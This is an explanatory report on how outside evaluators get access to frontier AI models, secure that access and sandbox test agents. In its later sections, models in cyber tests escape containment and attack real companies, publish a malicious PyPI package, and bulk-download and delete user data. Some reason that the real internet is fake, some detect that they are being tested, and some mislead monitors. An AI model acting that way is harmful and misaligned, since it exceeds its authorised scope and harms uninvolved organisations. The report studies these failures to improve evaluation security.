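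Withdrawing trust had become a more precise sanction since 2011. DigiNotar's customers had to replace their certificates in a hurry, and the Dutch government needed weeks to move its services. Entrust's existing certificates kept working until they expired, so websites had months to find another supplier. Browser makers can punish a large CA more easily when doing so doesn't break thousands of websites.

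Entrust's case was not unusual. Unmitigated Risk's *Incident Response Done Right*, an article by the certificate specialist Ryan Hurst, attributes over 57% of such removals at least partly to slow or mishandled responses. "At least partly" is a loose category, and a badly run CA is likely to have both worse systems and worse reports. Still, the figure fits the CCADB guidelines' advice that the quality of a CA's reports matters more than the number. CAs would have a reason to hide small incidents if browser makers judged them by the count alone.

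### Laboratories and product certifiers

Accredited testing laboratories and product certifiers also vouch for things that strangers rely on, but they report their mistakes mostly in private. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check that testing and calibration laboratories meet the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 and that product certifiers meet ISO/IEC 17065.

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must keep what it learns or produces while working for a customer confidential, unless the customer has published the information or agreed to its release. If the law compels the laboratory to disclose something, it must tell the customer unless the law forbids it. When its work is faulty, the standard also requires the laboratory to judge how serious the fault is and whether it affected earlier results. The laboratory may have to stop testing or withhold reports and, "where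 necessary", it notifies the customer and recalls the work.

If a laboratory that tests bicycle helmets finds that a sensor has been giving low readings for four months, it has to review the results from that period and warn the manufacturers whose helmets may have wrongly passed. The standard doesn't require it to tell cyclists or other laboratories that use the same sensor. Product safety law may require the manufacturers to recall the helmets, but even then the public might never learn about the laboratory's error.

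A certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 works under similar confidentiality, but it must keep a list of the products it has certified and correct its public information if it withdraws a certificate. A shop can therefore find out that a helmet has lost its certification, but it may not find out whether the helmet changed or the certifier made a mistake.

Inspectors from the accreditation body read the laboratory's records of faulty work and watch its staff carry out tests, then report their findings to the laboratory. The accreditation body publishes which tests the laboratory is accredited to perform, along with any suspension or withdrawal, but normally not the findings. Withholding the findings protects customers' trade secrets, which matters when a laboratory is testing a product that is not yet on sale, but it also means that laboratories seldom learn from one another's mistakes.

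### Why one system is public and the other private

The difference comes partly from who relies on the work. A laboratory's customer often orders a test for its own use, such as checking whether a batch of steel is strong enough, so telling the customer reaches the person at risk. A CA's paying customers are website owners, but a false certificate endangers visitors, who have no contract with the CA and whose names it does not know. Only a public report can reach those visitors or the browser makers who act for them. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because cyclists also rely on helmet tests by laboratories they did not choose.

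CAs and laboratories also differ in who can withdraw trust from them. Browser makers can stop trusting a CA with a software update, and they don't depend on its fees. Few websites would buy a certificate that Chrome rejects, even if every other browser accepted it, so a single strict browser maker can set the terms for every CA, including the demand for public reports. An accreditation body can also seriously harm a laboratory by withdrawing accreditation, because many customers and regulators accept only accredited results. But it usually charges the laboratories it inspects, and it has promised them confidentiality.

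Whether a certification body reports its own failures probably depends most on whether outsiders can detect them. Certificates are public, and anyone can run a program that looks for errors in them, so Entrust could not realistically have hidden the missing links in its certificates. The Let's Encrypt bug was harder to detect, because a certificate looks the same whether or not the CA checked the right record, but a member of the public still noticed that something was wrong. To catch the faulty helmet sensor, an outsider would have to buy the helmets and repeat the tests. A CA that conceals an error risks exposure and then removal, so confessing early is usually safer. A laboratory is much less likely to be exposed, as is an AI evaluator whose transcripts nobody else can read. For these organisations, a duty to report publicly would work only if they were honest or an inspector could examine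 their records.

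## How evaluators were given model access and kept it secure, 2023 to mid-2026

AI developers have much of the power over evaluators that browser makers have over certificate authorities, but they have mostly used it in private, negotiating access and security terms with one evaluator at a time.

### Voluntary agreements and private contracts

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, governments endorsed testing advanced AI. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (AISI), began testing models that year with the developers' agreement, since no law required them to take part. By October 2024, AISI had published results for four large language models and had tested several others before their release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) puts the total number of models tested at 30 between 2023 and 2025.

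From 2024, developers made similar voluntary agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The commerce secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to its official page. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre still seeks voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

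The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The centre lost two directors in 2026, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would start answering to two White House officials. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped the centre would gain influence and money.

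Private evaluators work under contracts or memoranda of understanding. Besides METR and Irregular, they include Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects outside evaluators to check a developer's own tests, apply independent methods and add to the developer's capacity. A contractor can add capacity without being independent, so an outsider's test isn't necessarily an independent check.

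The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific than most of these arrangements. Developers who sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". According to Charnock and colleagues, it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. It also entitles outsiders who monitor a released model to access the version with the fewest safeguards and see the model's reasoning.

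Actual testing periods have often been much shorter. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI wrote in 2024 that its most intensive tests could take several weeks. To save time, it designs and reviews its tests and drafts its report before the model arrives. It was also considering doing most of its testing on a similar model available earlier, though nobody had worked out how similar the two models would need to be.

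### What each form of access exposes

Most evaluators connect to models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. The weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can cut the connection at any time. An API still exposes the model to distillation, in which someone collects many answers and trains another model to imitate them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models this way.

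An API with the classifiers off also gives access to answers that the public should not get. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to mount a cyberattack. The evaluator's notes are sensitive too, since a prompt that defeats a filter during testing may still work after release.

Some evaluators can read a model's reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. If a model fails to break into a practice server, the reasoning may show whether it missed the flaw or found it and held back. But raw reasoning is useful to a competitor, who could train a model on the intermediate steps as well as the answers.

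A developer can also show evaluators the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). With token probabilities, the evaluator can supply the answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to calculate the chance that the model gives that exact answer.

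Token probabilities can also reveal part of a model's design. A model might calculate scores for 100,000 possible tokens from an internal list of only 5,000 numbers. The scores can then vary in only about 5,000 independent ways, however many prompts an outsider tries. An outsider can count those ways to find the length of the list, which is a clue to the model's size. Charnock and colleagues cite research that extracted such details from a commercial model.

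Fine-tuning, or extra training on the evaluator's own data, can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss. If the training data leaked, it could help others remove the model's safeguards. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model the riskiest kind of access, because a saboteur could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. That risk is much smaller if the evaluator changes a separate copy that the developer never releases.

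Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises and examine the model's internal calculations on the developer's machines. The developer then controls what leaves the building, except for what people remember, so an evaluator who works for several developers might accidentally reveal one company's methods to another. Working on site also makes it harder for evaluators to keep their unpublished tests secret from the developer.

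A developer gives up the most control when it hands over a model's weights. The recipient can run the model indefinitely, remove its safeguards and make copies, and the developer cannot take it back. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequately restricting access, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried full access to the internals of a closed model (one whose weights are not public) by January 2026.

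### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels so that evaluators, developers and policymakers could say more exactly what they meant by "access". With black-box access, evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some of its internals, and with white-box access, they see all of them.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
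|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, visible reasoning, a helpful-only version, classifiers on or off | Standing instructions to the model, dangerous topics in its training data, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, the classifiers' responses | Technical settings, detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater abilities |
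| AL3 | Full view of the internal calculations and the classifiers, more control over fine-tuning | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues link these levels to three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They accept that others may read the code differently.

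They argue that deeper access leads to fewer wrong conclusions. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so a black-box result depends heavily on how good the evaluator is at prompting. An evaluator might declare a model safe because nobody found the wording that brings out a dangerous ability. Fine-tuning the model or examining its internals can reveal abilities that prompting missed. More time and information also help evaluators avoid overstating a danger, since they can repeat tests and check their results against the developer's. But one kind of access can't always replace another. An evaluator might read all of the training data and still miss a backdoor that shows up in the model's internal calculations.

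The main arguments against deeper access are the security risks and the work of setting it up and supervising it, which falls on the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today, using APIs, confidentiality agreements and precautions from other industries. They are more convincing on accuracy than on security. The white-box findings come from models whose weights were already public, but there is no obvious reason why the methods would fail on closed models. The security precautions come largely from fields such as finance and medicine, where inspectors mostly handle confidential documents, whereas an evaluator's credentials can give a thief a working tool for attacking strangers. Some of the technology is also immature. For example, secure enclaves, protected hardware that lets an evaluator run calculations on data without seeing it, still needed everyone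 involved to be online at the same time.

### The RUSI framework

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the framework by Hurel and colleagues in May 2026. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and also consulted experts individually. The 39 participants included evaluators, security specialists and employees of AI developers. Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give, supported the project. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's.

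The framework describes seven threats and covers closed models tested by companies or independent researchers. It leaves out government regulators. AISI is neither a regulator nor a company, so it is unclear how far the framework applies to AISI.

| Threat | What could happen | Examples of recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights or distils the model | Systems that block exports, reviews of session logs |
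| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Only the information a test requires |
| Model manipulation | Someone plants a backdoor or removes safety controls | No separate entry |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards with crafted prompts or hidden instructions | Time limits on access, agreed ways to report weaknesses |
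| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive information | Staff training, tools that detect data leaks |
| Credential compromise | A thief uses an evaluator's login | Hardware security keys, duty to report breaches |
| Access persistence | An account still works after the test has ended | Automatic expiry, checklists for closing accounts |

An eighth category, weaponisation, covers the harm that could follow, such as a cyberattack using the model. Hurel and colleagues rate each combination of access and threat as high, medium or low, where "high" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. They base the ratings on published research, known incidents and the experts' opinions, and call them indicative. They found that even basic access carried some risk, so they want precautions at every level.

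The framework's list of controls has no entry for model manipulation, even though the framework rates permission to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access. "Sandboxed fine-tuning", which is listed under jailbreaks, would help prevent it. The framework also assigns every technical control to the developer and none to the evaluator. That makes sense for the developer's servers, but a developer can't enforce multifactor login on every laptop and server at an evaluator's office.

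Hurel and colleagues adopted the labels AL1, AL2 and AL3 but changed their definitions. They put raw reasoning and the model's standing instructions at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both at AL1. If a contract promised "AL1 access", the developer and the evaluator could disagree about whether it included the model's reasoning, which is the kind of confusion both papers were meant to prevent.

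The most serious omission is the risk to people outside the test. Hurel and colleagues mention models that misbehave but focus on harm that people cause or make worse. Their ratings cover the tools and network connections an agent uses, but mark weaponisation as not applicable to these. By May 2026, agents in Irregular's tests had used a network connection to attack real systems, which Anthropic discovered in July. This could have happened even if the developer and evaluator had followed every recommendation on stolen logins and leaked documents.

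### How the controls work

Before granting access, the developer vets the people who will use the model, and Hurel and colleagues recommend that it also assess the evaluator's security. Large evaluators can pass such checks more easily than a three-person university group, so strict vetting may narrow the range of outside opinion.

Each approved person should then have a named account. If researchers share a login, nobody can tell which of them downloaded a file, and removing one person means changing the password for everyone. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that shut off automatically. AISI divides its staff into groups with different access and keeps a list of who is in each. It also gives code names to each major developer and each pre-release test, so a stray message is less likely to reveal which unreleased model AISI is testing.

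Credentials for automated tests need different protection. A researcher can confirm a login with a hardware security key, but a program that runs overnight needs a secret key stored where it can read it. The developer can limit the damage from theft by restricting the secret key to one model, the evaluator's network addresses and a fixed period. Hurel and colleagues describe a theft in August 2025 of access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. The thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of data, which they searched for passwords.

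Logging helps a developer spot a stolen key or an attempt at distillation, but full logs would conflict with the no-logging guarantees that AISI has asked for. As a compromise, the developer could record who connected, when, and how much they used the model, while only the evaluator kept the transcripts. The developer would then see a sudden jump in use, but only the evaluator could see if an agent started attacking a stranger's server.

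Evaluators use secure rooms to examine material that is too sensitive to send out. Charnock and colleagues describe document review rooms, escorts for visitors and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. Secure rooms work well for reading a confidential safety report or examining a model's internals for a few days, but they are less practical for thousands of automated runs, which evaluators normally carry out on their own systems.

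When the work ends, the evaluator may have to delete the developer's data. Hurel and colleagues recommend contract terms on destroying data and rules for how long to keep transcripts. Deleting data early leaves less for a thief to steal, but it can destroy evidence of a containment failure. Anthropic did not discover a January 2026 incident until that August, when it searched old transcripts. A sensible contract would have the evaluator move transcripts to more restricted storage and keep them for a fixed period, perhaps a year or two, before deleting them.

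Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and may remove passages from their reports to keep trade secrets and dangerous details private. Hurel and colleagues also suggest that evaluators report dangerous capabilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours, and that contracts protect good-faith researchers from legal action. A developer has good reason to remove instructions for defeating its safeguards, but a clause that allows this could also let it suppress an embarrassing conclusion. The contract should therefore define which details the developer may remove and leave the conclusions to the evaluator.

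### Outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected companies because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source.

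According to Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with a guess about the model's online location, which drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

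Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments", as quoted in The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't name the vendor or describe it as an evaluator.

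If the reports are accurate, the contractor's login worked for a model the contractor had no permission to use, and little more than not knowing the model's address kept the group out. A separate permission check for each model would have stopped them even after they guessed the address. An evaluator's account needs the same check, since evaluators often work with several versions of a model and may have permission to use only one.

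David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. The same concern applies to testing, because each additional evaluator means more accounts to protect. Lindner also took the episode as a sign that China had the model, but he offered no evidence.

### What evaluators have published about their own security

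AISI published a fairly detailed account in October 2024. Besides its named lists and code names, it described regular attempts to break into its own development systems to test them, extra protection for staff devices and access to qualified security professionals. Government security experts helped AISI build its systems, and it follows government rules for commercially sensitive information. The account gives no results, so readers can't tell how often the break-in attempts succeeded or how quickly AISI fixed the weaknesses.

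The US centre's official page describes its tests but does not explain how it protects the models it receives. NIST does list a research agreement between the centre and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to study sensitive data without its owner handing it over. It also lists a text on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

AISI's practices are a poor guide to those of METR, Apollo Research or Irregular, because the government rules that bind AISI do not automatically apply to private organisations. Private evaluators' obligations depend largely on their agreements with each developer. When Hurel and colleagues published their framework in May 2026, no shared international standard existed for giving outsiders access to frontier models. They described access decisions as ad hoc and security expectations as inconsistent.

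## How test environments were isolated before July 2026

Evaluators had no common standard for handling access to models, but several isolated their agents with the same software, which AISI wrote and released for free. It works with Inspect, AISI's framework for running tests on models and recording the results. According to AISI, METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research switched from its in-house framework to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly because Inspect came with secure sandboxes for agents.

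AISI released a set of these sandboxes on 7 August 2025, with a guide to choosing between them, and introduced both in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. AISI also helped the US centre, METR and Apollo Research adopt them.

### How the toolkit separates the model from its commands

AISI built the toolkit because it found other sandboxes too limited for testing agents. Some could run Python code safely, for example, but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. An agent may need both for a long task, and evaluators can't easily predict which tools it will use.

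AISI keeps Inspect, which acts as the scaffold, outside the sandbox, so an agent can't just read the secret key for the model or the answer to the test from Inspect's files. The agent can still destroy everything inside the sandbox, but the evaluator can delete the sandbox and start again.

Isolation depends partly on how evaluators write their tools. AISI's documentation, *Sandboxing*, explains that Inspect's main program handles every tool call, but the resulting work, such as running a shell command, often needs to happen in an isolated environment. If an engineer adds a tool that converts documents and forgets to send the conversion to the sandbox, the tool runs on the evaluator's own machine, where a malicious document could do serious damage.

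In 2025 AISI worried mainly that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. It was also running more tests that asked agents to escape. It foresaw that an agent might one day attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, and it was still working on defences against such an attack.

### How an evaluator chooses a setting

The guide classifies isolation along three axes. The settings in this table are simple illustrations, not official levels.

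| Axis | What it controls | A loose setting | A strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Which tools the model has and whether it can run code | A full command line | Questions and answers only |
| Host | Whether the agent can reach the computer underneath the sandbox | A container on an engineer's laptop | A virtual machine on separate hardware |
| Network | Which other systems the agent can contact | The open internet | No connections |

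The toolkit offers three kinds of sandbox, which differ mostly in how they isolate the host. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with. It runs containers, which keep programs apart but share the core of the host's operating system. Kubernetes manages larger groups of containers and starts or stops them as demand changes. For high-risk tests, AISI offers Proxmox, which runs virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes it harder for an agent to escape to the host.

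AISI leaves the choice to the technical lead and a senior person responsible for the test, who decide case by case. A chemistry quiz needs no tools, so the other two axes hardly matter. If the agent has to write and run malware, a virtual machine with no outside connections makes sense. A test of web research needs the internet, but the evaluator could let the agent read pages while blocking it from filling in forms or sending messages.

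Strict isolation in one respect doesn't always make up for weak isolation in another. For example, AISI's cyber ranges used virtual machines with open internet access, a setup that protects the evaluator's computers but does almost nothing to protect anyone else's.

Host isolation also has limits. In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that advanced models could often escape badly configured sandboxes when asked to, though none solved the hardest scenarios.

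NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from the international network of government AI institutes, left sandbox configuration to other texts, including one by NIST and a protocol by METR.

### What Irregular had published

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, had written at length about how to make a test informative. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) sets out good practice for testing dangerous capabilities, with examples from cybersecurity. It starts from threat modelling, which means working out who might attack what, and how. Irregular's earlier series, *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, gives the steps in order. The evaluator identifies the decision that the results will inform, describes the risks, works out which abilities an attacker would need, sets the level at which those abilities become worrying, and then designs the test.

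Irregular described its testing platform in March 2025. The model had to find and exploit a software flaw in some challenges, and avoid detection or attack a simulated network in others. The challenges had five levels of difficulty, from "strawman" tasks to check that the model could follow simple orders, up to problems meant to challenge leading professionals. Irregular wrote most of the challenges so that models would not have seen the solutions in training.

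The model had a limited number of interactions to find the flag, which was usually a random string of characters. A run counted as a success if the flag appeared anywhere in the model's commands, their output or its answer. Irregular wanted scores that didn't depend on an expert's judgement. This makes results easier to compare, but it also lets an evaluator score thousands of runs without reading any.

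Irregular's description of the platform doesn't cover containment or internet access. *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, which introduced the company under its new name, called its tests "controlled simulations" without explaining the controls. The company's published advice was mostly about whether a test measures the right thing, rather than whether it can hurt anyone.

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that recent models had solved most of its separate tasks, even some rated hard. Irregular replaced these tasks with scenarios modelled on real attacks, in which the agent has to chain many steps together. No model it had tried could solve any of the new scenarios. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains why AISI had also moved from capture-the-flag tasks to cyber ranges.

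Realistic scenarios provide better evidence about real attacks, but they are easier to confuse with the real world. An agent told to find a flaw in one small program has little reason to look elsewhere, but an agent told to investigate a whole company, with a name and a network, may well search for that company online. Irregular's agents later attacked real systems during multi-stage scenarios of this sort.

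### An agent identifies AISI

AISI published two tests of its own systems before its incident. The first, *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, appeared on 20 April 2026. Researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform and asked it to find out as much as it could about where it was running and why. At first they blocked all outside connections except a route to the language models.

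The agent identified AISI by name from network settings and security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username and worked out which cloud provider and hardware AISI was using. It also obtained a list of more than a thousand fine-tuned models and used their names to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. Descriptive names like these can reveal what AISI's code names for pre-release tests are meant to hide.

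The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. When they added an intermediary to hide AISI's internal addresses, the agent bypassed it. Removing clues one at a time was evidently a poor defence. It would be safer to assume that the agent knows who is running the test and to limit what it can send out.

The researchers had asked the agent to investigate, so the exercise measured its ability to do so but didn't show whether it would investigate unprompted. The ability still matters because many of AISI's tests rely on outside services, such as code repositories and online documentation. AISI warned that an agent might include sensitive details in its requests to these services, either because a web page contained hidden instructions or because its own reasoning led it to.

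The agent also inferred that it was probably in a test. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do, which makes the results less reliable. AISI noted that removing as much as possible from the environment might not help, because an empty environment could also reveal the test.

### Models search AISI's platform for faults

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published on 7 July 2026, describes the second exercise. For two weeks, AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used several models to look for faults in a staging copy of the research platform, a separate version used for testing. The copy held no real data, but its defences matched those of the working platform, and the faults the models found applied to both.

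AISI assumed an attacker who had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach colleagues' data or steal their credentials. An agent that escaped onto a researcher's machine might have much the same access.

The teams asked a model to review the source code, let an agent probe the staging copy on its own, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. The source code review was the quickest of the three methods to set up and produced the most warnings of serious flaws. It also took the most staff time, because many warnings were exaggerated or described flaws that couldn't be exploited, and only experienced engineers could tell which.

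Both methods uncovered a fault in how the platform kept its users apart. By combining five steps, an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed the fault. One model found the route for less than £150 in usage fees, and the fees for the whole project came to less than £1,000. AISI fixed it, along with other weaknesses in permissions, configuration and the software supply chain.

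A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, so an evaluator with only that system could have missed the whole attack. A more advanced system detected some of the activity, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

The exercise was useful, and AISI planned to repeat it, but it tested for ways to reach AISI's own data. An agent allowed to use the internet can harm strangers without exploiting any fault in the platform. After its incident later that month, AISI acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to follow a test of such an agent in real time.

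### The argument over internet access

Evaluators allowed internet access to make their tests realistic. Suppose an agent in a cyber range finds an old file server and tries to download a public tool that would break into it. If the download is blocked, the agent may fail, and the evaluator may conclude that the model is harmless. A criminal using the same model would download the tool in seconds. A developer who relied on the test might then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

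AISI and Irregular both gave this reason after their incidents, though Irregular conceded that even controlled access "may allow models to exceed containment boundaries".

An evaluator could instead install likely tools in advance, or allow downloads only from approved sites. But the evaluator would then have to guess what the agent will need, and a capable agent may think of a method the evaluator didn't. The evaluator must also choose the approved sites carefully, because sites that host software often let visitors post messages too. The need for realism justifies letting an agent fetch tools, but not letting it write to anyone it likes. AISI had the means to restrict connections, since it was already using fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations other than the cyber ranges.

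Before July 2026, arguments against giving agents open internet access mostly concerned risks to the evaluator. AISI's April exercise had shown what an agent might leak. An agent with internet access can also find a published solution to the task, which makes the measurement unreliable. Risks to outsiders received less attention, although AISI's toolkit treated contact with external systems as something to control.

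Experts still disagreed after AISI's incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." The realism argument does little to justify testing without monitoring, because an agent can download its tools just as well while somebody is watching.

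### Why AISI did not revisit its judgement

AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had also not been clear to AISI that models with safety training needed explicit instructions about how to use the internet. Weak agents can't do much with an open connection, so uneventful tests of them were poor evidence about more capable agents.

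Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites METR's estimate that AI's ability in software engineering had doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have grown almost sevenfold between the toolkit's release and July 2026. The estimate doesn't cover hacking, but AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was also doubling every few months. Recent models had exceeded AISI's earlier trends. On 21 July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI had therefore published much of the evidence for a review itself.

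Part of the explanation is probably that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests. The toolkit's guide called for a decision about each test, but people rarely reconsider a standard setting. Evaluators also have a good reason to keep settings the same, because if AISI had turned off internet access for a new model, it couldn't have told whether a lower score came from the model or from the missing internet.

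Longer tests added to the risk because they gave an agent more time to stray from the intended route. AISI and Irregular had jointly found that evaluators must let recent models process a great deal of text to see what they can do in cyber tasks.

A fixed rule might have prompted AISI to review its network settings, for example whenever a model completed a range that no earlier model had completed. Claude Mythos Preview did this in the spring of 2026, months before the incident.

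## Irregular's open internet connection and how it came to light, January to September 2026

Irregular's test environment was open to the internet by mistake, unlike AISI's cyber ranges, which AISI had opened on purpose. Over about six months, agents used Irregular's connection to break into several real companies before anyone noticed.

The discovery followed a failure in an unrelated test. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from one of its own tests and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked whether its Claude models had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off.

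### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic began searching its transcripts on Thursday 23 July. It found suspicious ones the same day and stopped all its cyber tests. By Friday it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. All three happened in Irregular's environment and together involved six runs. On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations that Claude had broken into. It had reached two of them by 30 July, when it published its report.

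In each test, Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Claude therefore had some reason to think that a real server it came across was part of the exercise.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. Irregular had invented a company for the model to attack, but the invented name matched the web address of a real one. When the model had trouble reaching the practice target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead. It obtained passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data from the company's live systems. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

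Claude Mythos 5 caused damage less directly, by publishing a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. It expected the fictional company's systems to install the package. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure, although it hadn't known that the company existed when it published the package. Anthropic counts this company as the affected organisation. Its July report doesn't identify the owners of the other 14 systems.

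Early in that run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

The remaining run involved a research model that Anthropic uses internally. When the model could not reach its practice target, it searched roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the system was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

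### The fourth incident and a wider search

The first search missed an incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation that METR had agreed to conduct, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that it had not examined. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic published the new case in September.

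In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and the company wanted to publish quickly. The search covered the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, but Anthropic was wrong about at least one set of tests. The January transcript was not among those runs, so reading them more carefully would not have found it.

Anthropic's second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, so it did not depend on guessing which tests had been connected to the internet. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

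Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the method, though Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. The result also doesn't rule out milder incidents. Anthropic has documented a risk in relying on Claude to review Claude's transcripts. When it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation led them to conclude that nobody was being harmed. The September search used a different process and caught that incident, but a model's explanations can still mislead a reviewer that takes them into account.

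### How Anthropic's account of the models changed

Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, had carried on after recognising a real company, while the newest, the internal research model, had stopped. In July Anthropic took some encouragement from this. It thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against reading much into three cases.

It later tested this by resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript to see what else it might have done. The research model continued its attack in most reruns, so the most reassuring detail in the July report was probably due to luck.

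Anthropic also edited the evidence the models saw before restarting them. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A clearer prompt might therefore have prevented the attack on the company targeted because of its name, but it would have been less likely to stop Mythos 5.

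The July report had also understated the harm. It described access to the production database, but according to the September assessment, Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

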